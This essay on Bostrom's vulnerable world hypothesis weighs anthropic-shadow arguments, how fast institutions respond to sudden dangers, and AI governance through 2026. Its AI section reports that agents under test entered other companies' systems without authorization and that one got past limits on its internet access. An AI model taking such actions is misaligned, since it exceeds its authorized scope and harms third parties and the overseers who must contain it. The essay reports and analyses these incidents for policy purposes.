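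Ćirković and colleagues apply the argument to particle colliders, the source of Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" example. The physicists Piet Hut and Martin Rees had argued that colliders are safe because cosmic rays strike the Earth and the Moon with far more energy, and both have lasted about 4.5 billion years. Ćirković and colleagues reply that this survival is not reassuring, since nobody could have observed anything else. In *How unlikely is a doomsday catastrophe?*, Tegmark and Bostrom (2005) looked for evidence that avoids this problem. If some cosmic process often destroyed planets, observers would mostly live on planets that formed early. The Earth formed rather late, about 9.1 billion years after the Big Bang, which suggests that such catastrophes are rare.

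### Thomas's reply

The philosopher Teruji Thomas (2024), in *Dispelling the Anthropic Shadow*, replies that long survival is itself evidence of a low risk. Suppose Q is still 0.1, and people look back over 22 periods and find two eruptions, a rate of one in eleven. They want to know whether the true chance of an eruption in any period is one in eleven or one in two.

Their survival favours the lower figure by about 79,000 to 1, because eruptions at the higher rate would almost certainly have killed them all. Given that they survived, the two eruptions favour the higher figure by about 15 to 1, because people on a planet prone to frequent eruptions survive mainly when it happens to have few. Together, the two pieces of evidence favour the lower figure by about 5,000 to 1. Thomas thinks that believers in the anthropic shadow focus on the second piece of evidence and neglect the first.

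Thomas also imagines Jill, who lives on Mars and studies the Earth's eruptions. Her existence does not depend on them, so she can clearly treat the Earth's long survival as evidence. Jack, who lives on Earth, knows the same facts about its history. The only difference is that he knows he is Jack and she knows she is Jill, and Thomas sees no reason for that to change anyone's estimate of the chance of an eruption.

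Thomas admits that his analysis depends on the disputed question of when people should match their beliefs to known chances if those chances also affect how many people exist. A forum post, *Against Anthropic Shadow*, reaches a similar verdict with a different argument. The post could make the original argument work only by assuming that very many planets have observers, which it treats as tolerable, and by choosing a very specific "reference class", the group of observers among whom people count themselves. Bostrom himself has argued that anthropic conclusions deserve respect only if they hold up under different choices of that group.

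Thomas's argument is more convincing, because a fact is still evidence even if nobody could have observed the opposite. *A Pin and a Balloon* also claims that the anthropic shadow makes it more likely that some natural catastrophe, such as runaway global warming, is long overdue and that a small human action could set it off. If Thomas is right, that claim loses much of its support too.

The dispute matters less for the fixed-governance objection than it may seem. A war that killed 15 per cent of humanity would leave billions of witnesses, so it would not fall within the shadow. Even by the formula of Ćirković and colleagues, if P is 0.5 and Q is 0.9, survivors underestimate the risk by only about 5 per cent. Thomas's reply supports relying on history only where the record is long, and he says there is little to go on when a catastrophe would come from a new technology. Ćirković and colleagues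 also doubt that we can learn much from deep history about most man-made hazards. Colliders are unusual because similar collisions have occurred countless times in nature, while there is no comparable natural record for nuclear arsenals.

### When the first failure is the last

Much of the success in the table came from learning after failures. In *Existential Risks*, Bostrom observes that people have lived through wars, droughts and epidemics many times, and that trial and error has shaped their attitudes to risk. Trial and error works only if somebody can try again. For the same reason, selection between rival states cannot produce good institutions when one failure destroys every state.

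People learn from a warning shot if they survive it, find out what caused it and see that worse could follow. In his "easy nukes" scenario, Bostrom expects that after the ruin of a few great cities, many people would support jailing a hundred innocent people for every real plotter. Without such evidence beforehand, he warns, "the will to robust preventive action may never materialize". If a single release of a pathogen can kill billions, the first attack does the damage before anyone can act on the evidence.

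People can sometimes replace experience with calculation. In 1942 the physicist Edward Teller, who was working on the American bomb, realized that the heat of a nuclear explosion might start a self-sustaining reaction in the air or the sea. A small accident could not have shown whether this would happen. Robert Oppenheimer, who led the Los Alamos laboratory, ordered calculations, which indicated that the atmosphere would not ignite, and the first nuclear test in 1945 confirmed them. But the report on the calculations described the argument as complex and lacking a satisfactory experimental basis. Bostrom thinks it was lucky that American scientists made their mistake in the Castle Bravo calculation rather than the one about the atmosphere.

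### Dangers that start small

Defenders of adaptation can answer that dangers of this kind are rare. New technologies usually start out expensive, unreliable and confined to a few specialists, and they cause small failures long before they could cause a very large one. Even the atomic bomb fits this pattern. The first bombs destroyed cities, but the superpowers needed more than a decade to build enough of them to threaten civilization. Bostrom partly agrees, allowing that a black ball might stay difficult to use for several years. An essay published by IEET, a technology think tank, goes further, denying that humanity is too weak to recover from whatever errors people make in the normal advance of science and technology. The record does not support so broad a claim, because no such error has yet killed billions of people and recovery from one is therefore untested.

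The strength of the answer depends on how many small incidents occur for each catastrophic one. If one incident in a hundred is catastrophic, there is a 95 per cent chance of at least five smaller ones first, giving governments several chances to learn. If one in two is catastrophic, that chance falls to 3 per cent. Small wars, epidemics and industrial accidents are much more common than huge ones, so for most technologies the defenders are probably right to expect some warning.

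Small failures help only if people notice them and draw the right lesson. The Soviet government hid the cause of the Sverdlovsk deaths, and Aum Shinrikyo's anthrax attack made nobody ill, so the police did not recognize it at the time. Earlier hijackings had taught American crews to cooperate, because most hijackers wanted to land alive, but that lesson was wrong on 11 September 2001. Passengers on the fourth aircraft learned by telephone what had happened to the others and fought back, and the aircraft crashed in a field before reaching its target. If all four aircraft had struck in the same minute, the passengers could not have learned about the other attacks in time to respond.

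## How fast must institutions move when a capability arrives suddenly?

Most past responses to dangerous technology took years. Those delays were tolerable because the danger grew slowly or each incident did limited harm. A sudden jump in capability may remove both advantages, and much of Bostrom's case against waiting depends on that possibility.

### The case against waiting

Waiting is attractive because strong surveillance and global governance would reduce people's privacy and independence from the day they began, while the vulnerability that justified them might never appear. Bostrom argues against waiting for a clear threat, which he compares to letting the world sleep on, confident that it will leap out of bed when the alarm goes off.

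1. Under the plan, governments start to build protection only when a particular vulnerability is plain to everybody.
2. If protection depends on agreement between states, it takes years to explain, negotiate and set up.
3. If protection depends on watching individuals, a reliable surveillance system also takes years to build.
4. The time between a vulnerability becoming plain and the moment protection must work may be much shorter, in bad cases only hours or days.
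5. So for some vulnerabilities, protection has to be in place before anyone knows what the specific danger is.

The available time can be negative. Suppose biologists realize in March that a newly published method could let anyone make a lethal virus, and that an attacker could be ready by September. If the last sceptical governments accept this only in December, general agreement on the danger comes three months after protection was needed. Denial or the need to keep the method secret could cause such a delay.

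One very powerful state might impose protection on the others faster than they could agree on it. Bostrom mentions this route in a footnote, but adds that such a state would presumably already provide a weak form of global governance. The route is therefore available only in a world that has partly left the default condition.

The plan itself is most open to objection, because few people who expect governance to adapt think that governments will do nothing until they have convinced the last doubter. Several governments restricted CFC spray cans before anyone had measured ozone loss. But early action by a few countries is enough only if other countries cannot undo it, and a single release of a sufficiently deadly pathogen anywhere could undo it. Bostrom also does not estimate how many vulnerabilities would arrive with so little notice.

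### How long do rules and agreements take?

The United States government often takes years to regulate even fairly ordinary workplace dangers. GAO's *Workplace Safety and Health* (2012), a report by Congress's auditors, found that the Occupational Safety and Health Administration (OSHA) took between 15 months and 19 years to develop and issue each of its standards from 1981 to 2010, and more than seven years on average. Insurance Journal's *OSHA Hit for Taking Too Long to Adopt Workplace Safety Rules* (2012) reported that a quarter of the standards took more than a decade. Officials and outside experts blamed extra procedural requirements, changing priorities and strict review by the courts. OSHA had been studying silica dust, which causes lung disease and cancer, since 1974, but did not issue its modern silica rule until 2016.

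Even repeated fatal accidents did not always make regulators act faster. A witness told the Senate HELP Committee that, after several such accidents, federal investigators had recommended a rule to prevent combustible dust explosions. About two years later, sugar dust exploded at a refinery in Georgia and killed 14 workers. Three years after that, iron dust killed five more at another plant. OSHA dropped the proposed rule from its agenda in 2017.

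OSHA may be slower than most regulators because it has to meet a stricter legal standard. A government that feared the loss of a city would also try harder than one that feared another factory fire. But OSHA didn't need any foreign government's consent, and nobody disputed that dust can explode.

Negotiations between states tend to take longer as more of them join. The 23 participants in the first round of world trade talks, in 1947, took only about half a year to reduce 45,000 tariffs, according to VoxEU's *Why do trade negotiations take so long*. The Doha round began in 2001, came to include more than 150 members, and never reached an overall agreement. Later rounds also dealt with harder subjects, so the number of members may not be the only reason for the delay. But Rose and Moser found a similar pattern in 88 regional trade agreements from 1988 to 2009, which took an average of 28 months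 to negotiate. Talks lasted longer when more countries took part and when they came from different regions, and ended sooner when the countries were richer and more open to trade. Willing partners can finish very quickly, as India and Sri Lanka did in 1998 when they concluded a trade agreement after 26 days of negotiation.

After signing a treaty, governments still have to ratify it, which adds further delay. Onderco and Vignoli (2025), in *Treaty legalization, security interests, and ratification of multilateral disarmament treaties*, stress that ratification delays have serious consequences for disarmament. The Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty opened for signature in 1996 and is still not in force thirty years later, because several countries whose ratification it requires, including the United States and China, have not ratified it.

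### Two illustrations

How much a delay matters depends on how dangerous each year of it is. As a first illustration, let h be the yearly hazard, the rate at which disaster strikes while there is no protection, and let L be the response time in years. If the hazard is constant and begins as soon as people recognize the danger, the chance of disaster before protection works is

P = 1 − e^(−hL)

If the hazard is h per year and institutions take L years to respond, the chance of getting through those years safely is e^(−hL). With a hazard of 1 per cent a year and a response that takes 25 years, the chance of disaster is 22 per cent. If the hazard is 50 per cent a year, the chance of disaster is 63 per cent even when the response takes only 2 years. Disaster is almost three times as likely in the second case, although institutions respond about twelve times as fast.

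The table applies the formula to other response times, including OSHA's fastest standard (15 months) and its average according to the Senate testimony (7 years and 9 months).

| Response time | Hazard of 1 per cent a year | Hazard of 10 per cent a year | Hazard of 50 per cent a year |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 month | 0.1 per cent | 0.8 per cent | 4 per cent |
| 15 months | 1 per cent | 12 per cent | 46 per cent |
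| 2 years | 2 per cent | 18 per cent | 63 per cent |
| 7 years 9 months | 7 per cent | 54 per cent | 98 per cent |
| 25 years | 22 per cent | 92 per cent | Nearly 100 per cent |

To keep the chance of disaster to 5 per cent, governments would have to respond within about five years at the lowest of these hazards, six months at the middle one and five weeks at the highest. No treaty on record came into force within five weeks of anyone recognizing the danger it addressed.

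Some scientists say that if they don't make a dangerous discovery, somebody else will. Bostrom replies that even if they are right, delaying it by a month could matter if the technology brings a significant risk every month until defences are ready. The same arithmetic supports him, since a 50 per cent annual risk of disaster is about 4 per cent a month. The delay removes that month's risk only if work on defences continues in the meantime.

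For the second illustration, suppose a danger doubles every d years, and protection is always just good enough for the danger as it stood L years earlier. The danger then exceeds the protection by a factor of 2^(L/d). With a ten-year lag, that factor is 2 if the danger doubles every ten years, 32 if it doubles every two years, and about 1,000 if it doubles every year. The institutions are equally quick in all three cases. People who had lived comfortably with a factor of 2 might conclude that their institutions were good at keeping up, even though the gap was small only because the danger grew slowly.

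Real dangers seldom grow as regularly as these calculations assume. A hazard may fall as people learn to be careful, and nothing doubles forever. Governments can also prepare for growth in advance, as engineers do when they build a sea wall higher than the last flood. But the calculations show that we can learn little from a response time until we know how fast the danger is growing and how likely it is to cause harm in the meantime.

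### Too early to know, too late to control

The British scholar David Collingridge argued in 1980 that societies have trouble controlling a technology at any stage of its development, a problem now known as Collingridge's dilemma. Early on, a technology is easy to change, but nobody knows enough about its harms to justify changing it. By the time the harms are apparent, "control has become costly and slow", in a passage quoted by Genus and Stirling in *Collingridge and the dilemma of control*. People have by then built factories, habits and businesses around the technology, and many of them will resist a change. Ignorance therefore delays recognition of the danger, and dependence on the technology slows the response. With a black ball like "easy nukes", the resistance would come from businesses that depend on the ingredients, since nobody would lobby for the weapon itself.

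Lawyers call a related difficulty the pacing problem, in which technology changes faster than laws and regulations. Legislatures deadlock, agencies accumulate procedures and court cases drag on, so some activities fall under outdated rules and others under none. In 2008 opponents of the Large Hadron Collider, who feared that it could destroy the Earth, asked the European Court of Human Rights to stop it. The court refused to issue an emergency order before the collider started up that September, and a spokesperson said that a ruling on the merits could take several years.

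*The Pacing Problem, the Collingridge Dilemma, Technological Determinism* (2018) treats Collingridge's dilemma as, in a sense, a restatement of the pacing problem. The two overlap, but faster lawmaking would solve only the pacing problem. A parliament that could pass any law overnight would still not know which law to pass about a technology whose harms nobody understood.

Bennett Moses (2007), in *Recurring Dilemmas*, objects to the familiar picture of law losing a race against technology, because it assumes that the progress of each can be measured and compared. Most inventions, such as the electric can opener, need no new law. Technology creates legal problems when it lets people do something new, and she distinguishes four kinds. The new activity may need a special law to restrict or encourage it, people may be unsure how existing law applies to it, existing rules may cover too much or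 too little, or a rule may have lost its original justification.

Her criticism also applies to the doubling calculation, which puts danger and protection on a single scale. It is better to ask what a particular danger requires that institutions cannot yet do, and sometimes the answer is nothing. Fairfield, in *Runaway Technology*, insists that "law can keep up" and is often far ahead of technology. *Law Proofing the Future* (2026) similarly argues that the general tools of the common law, the rules judges develop case by case, already deal with most new technologies better than hurried special legislation does. A general rule applies without delay to the harms it already covers, as the law against murder does whatever weapon is used.

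This is a good answer to people who think every invention needs its own statute, but it does little to answer Bostrom. Mass murder with a new pathogen would be illegal from the first day, and in many countries so would preparing for it. But the police might be unable to find the attacker in time. Courts mostly act after someone has done harm, which is too late if the harm is devastation. For a Type 1 vulnerability, then, the relevant response time is how long it takes to build a working capacity to stop attackers, which may be longer than it takes to write the law.

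The record since Collingridge wrote is better than his dilemma suggests. *Social Control of Technological Risks* reviews some forty years of environmental and safety regulation, mostly in the United States, and finds that controls usually lagged and then caught up. Regulators began to clean up cars, for example, only after millions of dirty ones were on the road. The article adds that this counts as success only if nature is "sufficiently forgiving", meaning that no environmental system suddenly collapses or changes irreversibly while the rules catch up.

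The article also explains some of the variation in speed. The novelty of the mechanism of harm predicted delay better than the novelty of the technology. Regulators did well when a new technology caused harm in a familiar way, because they could recognize the danger early and already had tools for it. They were slower when the harm came about in a way scientists had only just discovered, as with smog from car exhaust or ozone loss from CFCs. Scientists first had to settle honest disagreements, and companies with money at stake added more.

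That mildly supports the fixed-governance objection. People already know what a nuclear explosion or an epidemic does, so a technology that suddenly made one easier to cause would need less explanation than the ozone hole did. Something like Bostrom's "surprising strangelets" would be much harder to recognize. The review also found that risks were hardest to manage when a technology gave people a broad, loosely defined capability, because the harm depended on what millions of people chose to do with it.

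### Time while only experts can use it

Bostrom concedes that only experts may be able to use a black ball for its first several years, and this reprieve, as he calls it, helps his critics on timing. Suppose, again for illustration, that a technology carries a hazard of 0.1 per cent a year for five years while only experts can use it, and 50 per cent a year once anyone can. If protection takes four years, the chance of disaster before it works is 0.4 per cent. If it takes six years, the chance is about 40 per cent, and if it takes seven, 63 per cent. Almost all the risk comes after the fifth year, so a government that needs six years gains far more from saving one year than from making the experts slightly more trustworthy.

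Even if most technologies allow a reprieve, it is useful only to people who know it has begun. They also have to guess how long it will last, and a new tool or a clear set of instructions could end it early. Governments may also waste it, as they did when the United States had the atomic bomb to itself for four years and they failed to agree on international control. A technology that is difficult for individuals may be easy for a large state from the start, so the reprieve offers little protection against a Type 2a vulnerability.

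### What speeds up in an emergency?

An institution's response time can vary. An hour after the first hijacked aircraft hit the World Trade Center on 11 September 2001, American air traffic managers ordered every civilian aircraft in the country's airspace to land. About 4,500 landed, most within two and a half hours. Seventeen days after the attacks, the UN Security Council required every member state to freeze terrorists' money and deny them safe haven. A treaty with the same requirements would have taken years to negotiate and ratify.

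Both responses were fast because the authority to act already existed. The managers could give orders to pilots who were used to obeying them, and the UN Charter had let the Security Council bind all members since 1945. But many governments then took years to implement the new financial rules. The Council can move this fast only when none of its five permanent members vetoes the action, and in September 2001 none of them wanted to protect al-Qaeda.

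Scientific research can also stop quickly. In July 1974 a group of leading biologists publicly asked colleagues to postpone certain experiments that combined DNA from different organisms, and researchers largely complied until they had agreed on safety rules. *Social Control of Technological Risks* attributes the control of such research to public funding, existing review procedures and small networks of scientists who know one another. Nobody knew how large the risk was, but people who could stop the work were easy to find. According to the article, the good outcome might have been due to sound judgement or just luck. A similar appeal would have much less effect on thousands of amateurs working at home.

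In 2020 drug companies showed that money and urgency can greatly speed up a technical project. Scientists published the genetic sequence of the new coronavirus in January, and Moderna settled on the design of its vaccine within days. Vaccine development normally takes many years, but Britain began mass vaccination with a different vaccine that December. Companies ran stages of development side by side, and governments paid for doses before anyone knew whether they would work. Scientists had already done much of the groundwork in earlier research on related viruses. The trials still took months because researchers had to wait to see who fell ill. By the end of the year, governments had reported about 1.8 million deaths from the disease.

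An emergency shortens some parts of a response much more than others. A surveillance system might normally need three years of political argument, two years of negotiation and four years of construction and testing. A crisis might reduce the argument and the negotiation to a month each, and unlimited money might halve the construction and testing time. The total would fall from nine years to two years and two months, but at a hazard rate of 50 per cent a year, the chance of disaster before the system worked would still be about 66 per cent.

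Legal emergency powers also have limits. OSHA can issue a temporary standard without the usual long procedure if workers face a "grave danger", but Construction Dive reported that it had not done so since 1983 and had relied on enforcement and education when hazards were urgent. A court had struck down the 1983 standard, which covered asbestos. OSHA used the power again during the pandemic. In November 2021, about twenty months after the emergency began, it told large employers to require vaccination or regular testing, and the Supreme Court blocked the rule ten weeks later. Judges had good reason to ask whether Congress had given the agency such broad authority, but the case shows that a government cannot count on an emergency power it has rarely used.

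Haste also produces mistakes. *Law Proofing the Future* describes a recurring pattern in which a new technology inspires wonder, then fear, then brittle laws that protect established companies. A legislature can repeal a bad rule about social media before it does much damage, but a surveillance system that governments build in a panic could be much harder to remove.

Between rival states, a fast response can be dangerous. On 30 July 1914 Russia ordered general mobilization, partly because its generals feared that Germany would be ready first. Germany sent an ultimatum the next day and declared war the day after that. Because each government reacted quickly to a threat it could see, diplomats had almost no time to prevent the war.

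## Has the response to AI in 2025 and 2026 kept pace?

Bostrom names AI as a possible source of black balls, and it is the best-measured current case of a fast-growing capability. It could create more than one of his types of vulnerability. If AI let amateurs design pathogens or shut down power grids, that would be Type 1. If two governments each feared that the other was about to gain a decisive lead, that would be Type 2a. Developers who meant no harm could also lose control of their own system, which would resemble Type 0. Since 2025, companies have responded to incidents within weeks, while laws have taken from about one year to more than five. Talks between the United States and China have so far produced mainly promises.

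### How fast are capabilities growing?

METR, a nonprofit that tests AI systems, measures a model's ability by its time horizon, the length of task it can complete with a 50 per cent success rate. Task length is the time people took to do the same work, on a large set of tasks mostly in software. METR (2026) put the horizon at one hour for Claude 3.7 Sonnet, released in February 2025, and at more than five hours for Claude Opus 4.5, released that November. On these figures, the horizon had doubled every 89 days since 2024. METR lowered its estimates for recent models by up to 20 per cent in March, and later calculations gave a doubling time closer to four months.

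By May 2026 METR's test could no longer reliably measure the best models. Its running chart of results, *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models*, warned that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. In November, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) presented new results for METR. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), these covered much longer and more open-ended tasks. Some capabilities were still improving exponentially, but the models did worse on tasks that called for judgement. When METR asked the models to design new tests of AI, its staff found none of the designs useful.

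The doubling time of AI time horizons is more certain than the horizons themselves. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) found that allowing for uncertainty in how long the tasks take humans changed the doubling time by less than 10 per cent. A systematic error in those times, however, could shift the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction. Tenfold increases in the horizon also don't all represent the same amount of progress. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that a 2-minute task is almost as hard for AI as a 30-minute one. Going from 3 minutes to 30 was therefore much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

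Hacking tests are better evidence of danger. The AI Security Institute, a British government body, estimated in December 2025 that the length of cyber tasks models could complete unaided was doubling roughly every eight months. In April 2026 Claude Mythos Preview became the first model to complete the Institute's simulated attack on a small, weakly defended company network. The Institute's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (2026) reports that by December two OpenAI models had broken into a better protected network in every completed run. They found routes that the designers had not planted. An earlier OpenAI model, GPT-5.6 Sol, failed every time. The test had taken five months to design and build, and one of the two newer models solved it in just over five hours, according to The Jakarta Post's *OpenAI models crack 'hardest' UK cybersecurity test* (2026).

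The Institute tested the models with their safeguards switched off and no human defenders opposing them. In Infosecurity Magazine's *UK Security Agencies Warn of Major Shift in AI's Offensive Capabilities*, Peter Haigh of Britain's National Cyber Security Centre cautions that the result does not prove AI can reliably break into any well-protected organization. He adds that the simulated network may be more secure than many real ones.

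Results from everyday work are less impressive. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that its agents' success rate on research tasks that would take a person two to four hours rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. A reader of METR's chart would expect the best models to complete most tasks of that length. Naam's *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* argues from such data that people who extrapolate the chart overestimate what AI can do in practice by a large and growing margin.

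The faster estimates may be the better guide for hacking, though. Developers can most easily train models by trial and error on tasks whose results a computer can check. A computer can check whether a break-in succeeded more easily than whether a treaty is wise, so AI may speed up attacks sooner than it speeds up the institutions that have to respond. Task length is not the same as danger, but if danger did double every four months, protections a year out of date would face eight times the danger they were designed for.

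AI may also be speeding up its own development. METR spent eleven weeks reviewing internal data at Anthropic, which makes the Claude models. Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026) reports METR's conclusion that by October 2026 Anthropic was improving its models on well-defined tasks about twice as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025. The true figure could be from 1.3 to 3 times. METR attributed roughly 80 per cent of the acceleration to Anthropic's use of AI in its own work, but called that estimate very uncertain. Readers cannot check much of this, because Anthropic removed most of the evidence that METR considered most useful.

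### Responses at three speeds

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing entered another company's systems without authorization. At the end of that month, Anthropic disclosed that its models had also entered outside systems during badly configured tests, as early as April. Both companies then suspended some of their work. The table compares these pauses with laws and international agreements.

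| Who acted | Measure | From first step to effect | Binding? | Position in early December 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI | Two-week pause in part of its training | July to August 2026 | No | Largest planned training run restarted on 28 August |
| Anthropic | Pause in outside cyber tests and riskier training | July to August 2026 | No | Training pause lasted several weeks |
| OpenAI | Wider pause, and GPT-6.1 Astra withheld | Days, in September 2026 | No | Planned October release dropped; a later model has undergone testing |
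| European Union | AI Act rules for general-purpose models | April 2021 to August 2026 | Yes | The European Commission can fine developers |
| California | SB 53 | January 2025 to January 2026 | Yes | Large developers must publish safety plans and report serious incidents |
| New York | RAISE Act | March 2025 to January 2027 | Yes | Main duties not yet in force |
| United States and China | Dialogue and channel for reporting AI incidents | Announced September 2026 | No | No public record of an alert |
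| United States and China | Humans to stay involved in military decisions that use AI | Announced November 2026 | No | No published way to check |

The companies acted quickly because they did not need anyone else's agreement. OpenAI announced its first pause on 18 August, about four weeks after it traced the July intrusion to its own agents. On 20 September another agent got past the limits on its internet access. OpenAI stopped that training run and within days paused most other work that let its most capable models use tools. Reuters then reported that OpenAI had shelved GPT-6.1 Astra, which had not reliably stayed within its authorized scope in internal tests.

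These pauses changed what the companies did, but each company decided for itself when to stop and restart, and its decision did not bind its rivals. OpenAI also reports that documented staff time on safety and alignment rose by 77 per cent between January and September, with faster growth after the July incident. That increase does not show whether the extra work made the models safer.

Laws took much longer. The European Commission proposed the AI Act in April 2021, before ChatGPT existed, and legislators added specific rules for general-purpose models during the negotiations. Those rules applied from August 2025, and the Commission could enforce them with fines from August 2026. The process took more than five years, even though no rival power had to consent. The EU has also postponed the Act's duties for high-risk uses of AI, such as choosing whom to hire, to December 2027 and August 2028.

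American states acted faster but required less of developers. California's SB 53 took effect about a year after its introduction, following the governor's 2024 veto of a stricter bill. New York's RAISE Act has similar requirements for safety plans and incident reports, and Illinois has its own measure, SB 315. Neither California's law nor New York's requires developers to get permission before releasing a model. Such laws can help officials recognize a danger sooner, but they do little to stop it.

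International steps have been the weakest. At a summit in September, Trump and Xi agreed to a dialogue on the risks and benefits of AI and to a channel for reporting incidents. Berkowitz (2026), in *U.S. and China agree to "super intelligence" dialogue amid AI tensions*, reported that the two sides would meet for the dialogue by November. The White House called it the "Super Intelligence Dialogue" and Beijing called it the "AI Dialogue", according to *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026).

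Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said on 10 November that the two sides also expected to share methods for testing models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). Nine days later, Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen and promised greater cooperation on AI but announced no major breakthrough (The Straits Times, *Xi embraces Trump as China's best option to contain chip row*). Bessent then said the two leaders had agreed that humans should always be involved in military decisions that use AI (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans*, 2026).

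A channel for alerts could still be useful, because governments can set one up without settling their larger disputes. Washington and Moscow had a working hotline within ten months of the Cuban missile crisis. The hotline helped leaders communicate but did not limit their weapons, and the AI channel likewise would not limit what either country builds.

### The adaptation buffer

Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former member of OpenAI's board, offers one way to judge whether a response is fast enough. In *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (2025), she observes that the first model to reach a dangerous level of skill is usually very expensive, and few people have access to it. Matching that level then rapidly becomes cheaper, until people can run an equally capable model on their own computers. She calls this interval an adaptation buffer, because people know what attackers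 will soon be able to do and still have time to prepare. The buffer is roughly the warning time for misuse by individuals.

The falling cost is also why Toner doubts that governments can keep a dangerous capability scarce forever. She imagines that the amount of uranium needed for a bomb kept shrinking. Inspectors could watch the enrichment plants at first, but eventually they would have to watch everyone with a large enough plot of land, because ordinary soil contains traces of uranium. Restrictions on AI can still provide time to prepare. Toner suggests that developers can lengthen this buffer by delaying the wide release of a capability, and researchers can lengthen it by forecasting the capability more clearly, so that preparation starts earlier.

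The lag between the best models and open-weight models, which anyone can download and run, gives a rough estimate of the buffer's length. In 2025 the research group Epoch AI estimated that this lag averaged about three months on its index of general capability. On cyber tasks, the AI Security Institute measured a lag of 6 to 10 months through most of 2025 and 4 to 7 months for more recent models.

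If the more recent figure applied to Claude Mythos Preview, open-weight models would have matched it between August and November 2026. They would match GPT-6 Astra, which OpenAI began to release in September, between January and April 2027.

The real buffer could be longer if a company discovers a capability months before it releases the model, which gives it extra time to warn defenders. It could be shorter if attackers can get round the safeguards on a closed model, because they then don't have to wait for an open-weight one. Toner also mentions that a new technique could suddenly make models already in circulation much better at hacking.

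Only some protections can be put in place within a few months. Haigh advises organizations to fix vulnerabilities within hours and to disconnect old systems that they cannot update. He admits that none of this advice is new, and many organizations have not followed it. Suppose a hospital needs two years to replace its old equipment and starts as soon as the dangerous capability appears. With a buffer of 4 to 7 months, it would be exposed for 17 to 20 months.

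The response in biology looks slower still. In April 2025 Toner judged that the buffer had already begun for models that can help novices create known pathogens. One defence she mentions is screening DNA orders. The American screening rules take full effect in October 2027, thirty months after she wrote, and even then they will cover only federally funded research. Attackers still need materials and laboratory skill, which AI does not supply, so the danger may develop more slowly than in hacking, but if it does not, the rules will come much too late.

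Toner does not claim that the strategy will always work. If several new threats arrived within a few years, together with economic or political upheaval, she would not like "our chances". She also limits her argument to misuse by people. Societies have long experience of people misusing dangerous tools, but none of machines more capable than their makers, and she is less confident that adaptation would help with those.

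### Stronger defences or a slower frontier?

In *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI*, Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues (2024) define adaptation as reducing the expected harm from a given capability once it has spread to a given extent. They think controlling which systems exist gets harder as more developers become able to build them, and that it blocks good uses along with bad ones. They distinguish measures that avoid a harmful use, defend against it or remedy the damage. Against cyberattacks on hospitals, for example, police could arrest people who sell hacking services, and hospitals could update their software and keep backups. The approach offers several chances to prevent a disaster, but it works less well if the damage from a single attack is too great to repair.

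The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor also favour building defences. In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), they argued that AI will change the economy slowly, because organizations need years to change how they work. The dangers could arrive sooner. In a later essay for the Knight First Amendment Institute, *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention*, they point out that an attacker can cause harm without waiting for any organization to adopt AI.

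Kapoor and Narayanan base their reassurance about misuse on the balance between attack and defence. For years, automated tools have found software flaws on a scale no human could match, and attackers could download these tools freely. Defenders benefited too, partly because they had better access to their own systems. Kapoor and Narayanan think AI can help defenders in the same way if governments and companies invest in this use. They concede that early computer worms caused great damage before defences improved, and that schools, hospitals and power grids are now at real risk.

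They also suggest how to tell an extraordinary government response from an ordinary one, which the ordinary-course reading of Bostrom's hypothesis requires. A measure is more extraordinary if it acts on harms not yet demonstrated, restricts people who are not directly responsible for them, or bypasses normal government process. An emergency order banning the release of powerful models would meet all three criteria, while a law funding better hospital security would meet at most the first.

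By this test, ordinary measures might be enough, but Kapoor and Narayanan do not think the American government is taking them quickly. They call its resilience policies "underwhelming" and found no concrete federal action on transparency and audits, although people on both sides of the debate support both measures. They blame the slow response on procedures and veto points that have built up over decades. Their criticism weakens the case for relying on ordinary adaptation because they are two of its leading supporters.

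Dario Amodei, the head of Anthropic, wants to slow the most advanced AI development. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, published in September 2026, he wrote that AI was starting to improve AI across the industry. He proposed putting outside evaluators in companies, coordinating the pace of progress between companies, and seeking international cooperation. Anthropic committed to the first step, and Sam Altman of OpenAI promised to match it. The other two steps require rivals to cooperate. A coordinated slowdown might also benefit companies that already lead.

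METR's review of Anthropic resembles the first step, although it began a month before Amodei's essay appeared. METR could see unreleased results and interview staff, far more access than outsiders usually get. But Anthropic decided what the public could read, and METR had no power to stop anything it found alarming.

Slowing the frontier would not lengthen the buffer for a capability that already exists. If the leading companies stopped for six months, open-weight developers could still copy their existing work, so a hospital that feared today's hacking tools would gain little. The pause would postpone the next dangerous capability by six months, which would help if governments used the time to prepare. But open-weight developers might be closer behind by then, in which case the capability would spread sooner after it arrived.

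The case for slowing down is stronger if the danger comes from the systems themselves. In the incidents of 2026, no outside attacker directed the agents to break in. Governments could find and regulate the few companies that can train the most advanced models, much as they found the makers of CFCs, but nobody could find and regulate everyone who runs an open-weight model.

### Change in both directions

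The response to AI is strong evidence against a forecast that institutions will not change. Within two years, companies delayed valuable products, two large American states passed laws on advanced AI, and rival powers began to discuss its risks. But some changes weakened governance or made cooperation harder. The EU postponed part of its AI law, and the United States tightened its restrictions on chip exports to China days before the Shenzhen meeting. In Shenzhen, Xi called for coordination on safety, while Trump said the United States opposed global regulation that could control or restrain AI, according to EconoTimes' *Trump Rejects Global AI Rules as Xi Urges U.S.-China Safety Coordination* (2026).

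The semi-anarchic default condition also remains in place. No international authority can stop a government from training a dangerous model, and police cannot reliably find everyone who might misuse one. Governments may do more, since the British prime minister, Andy Burnham, has promised to put AI at the top of the agenda when Britain takes over the G20 presidency next year, but so far this is only a promise.

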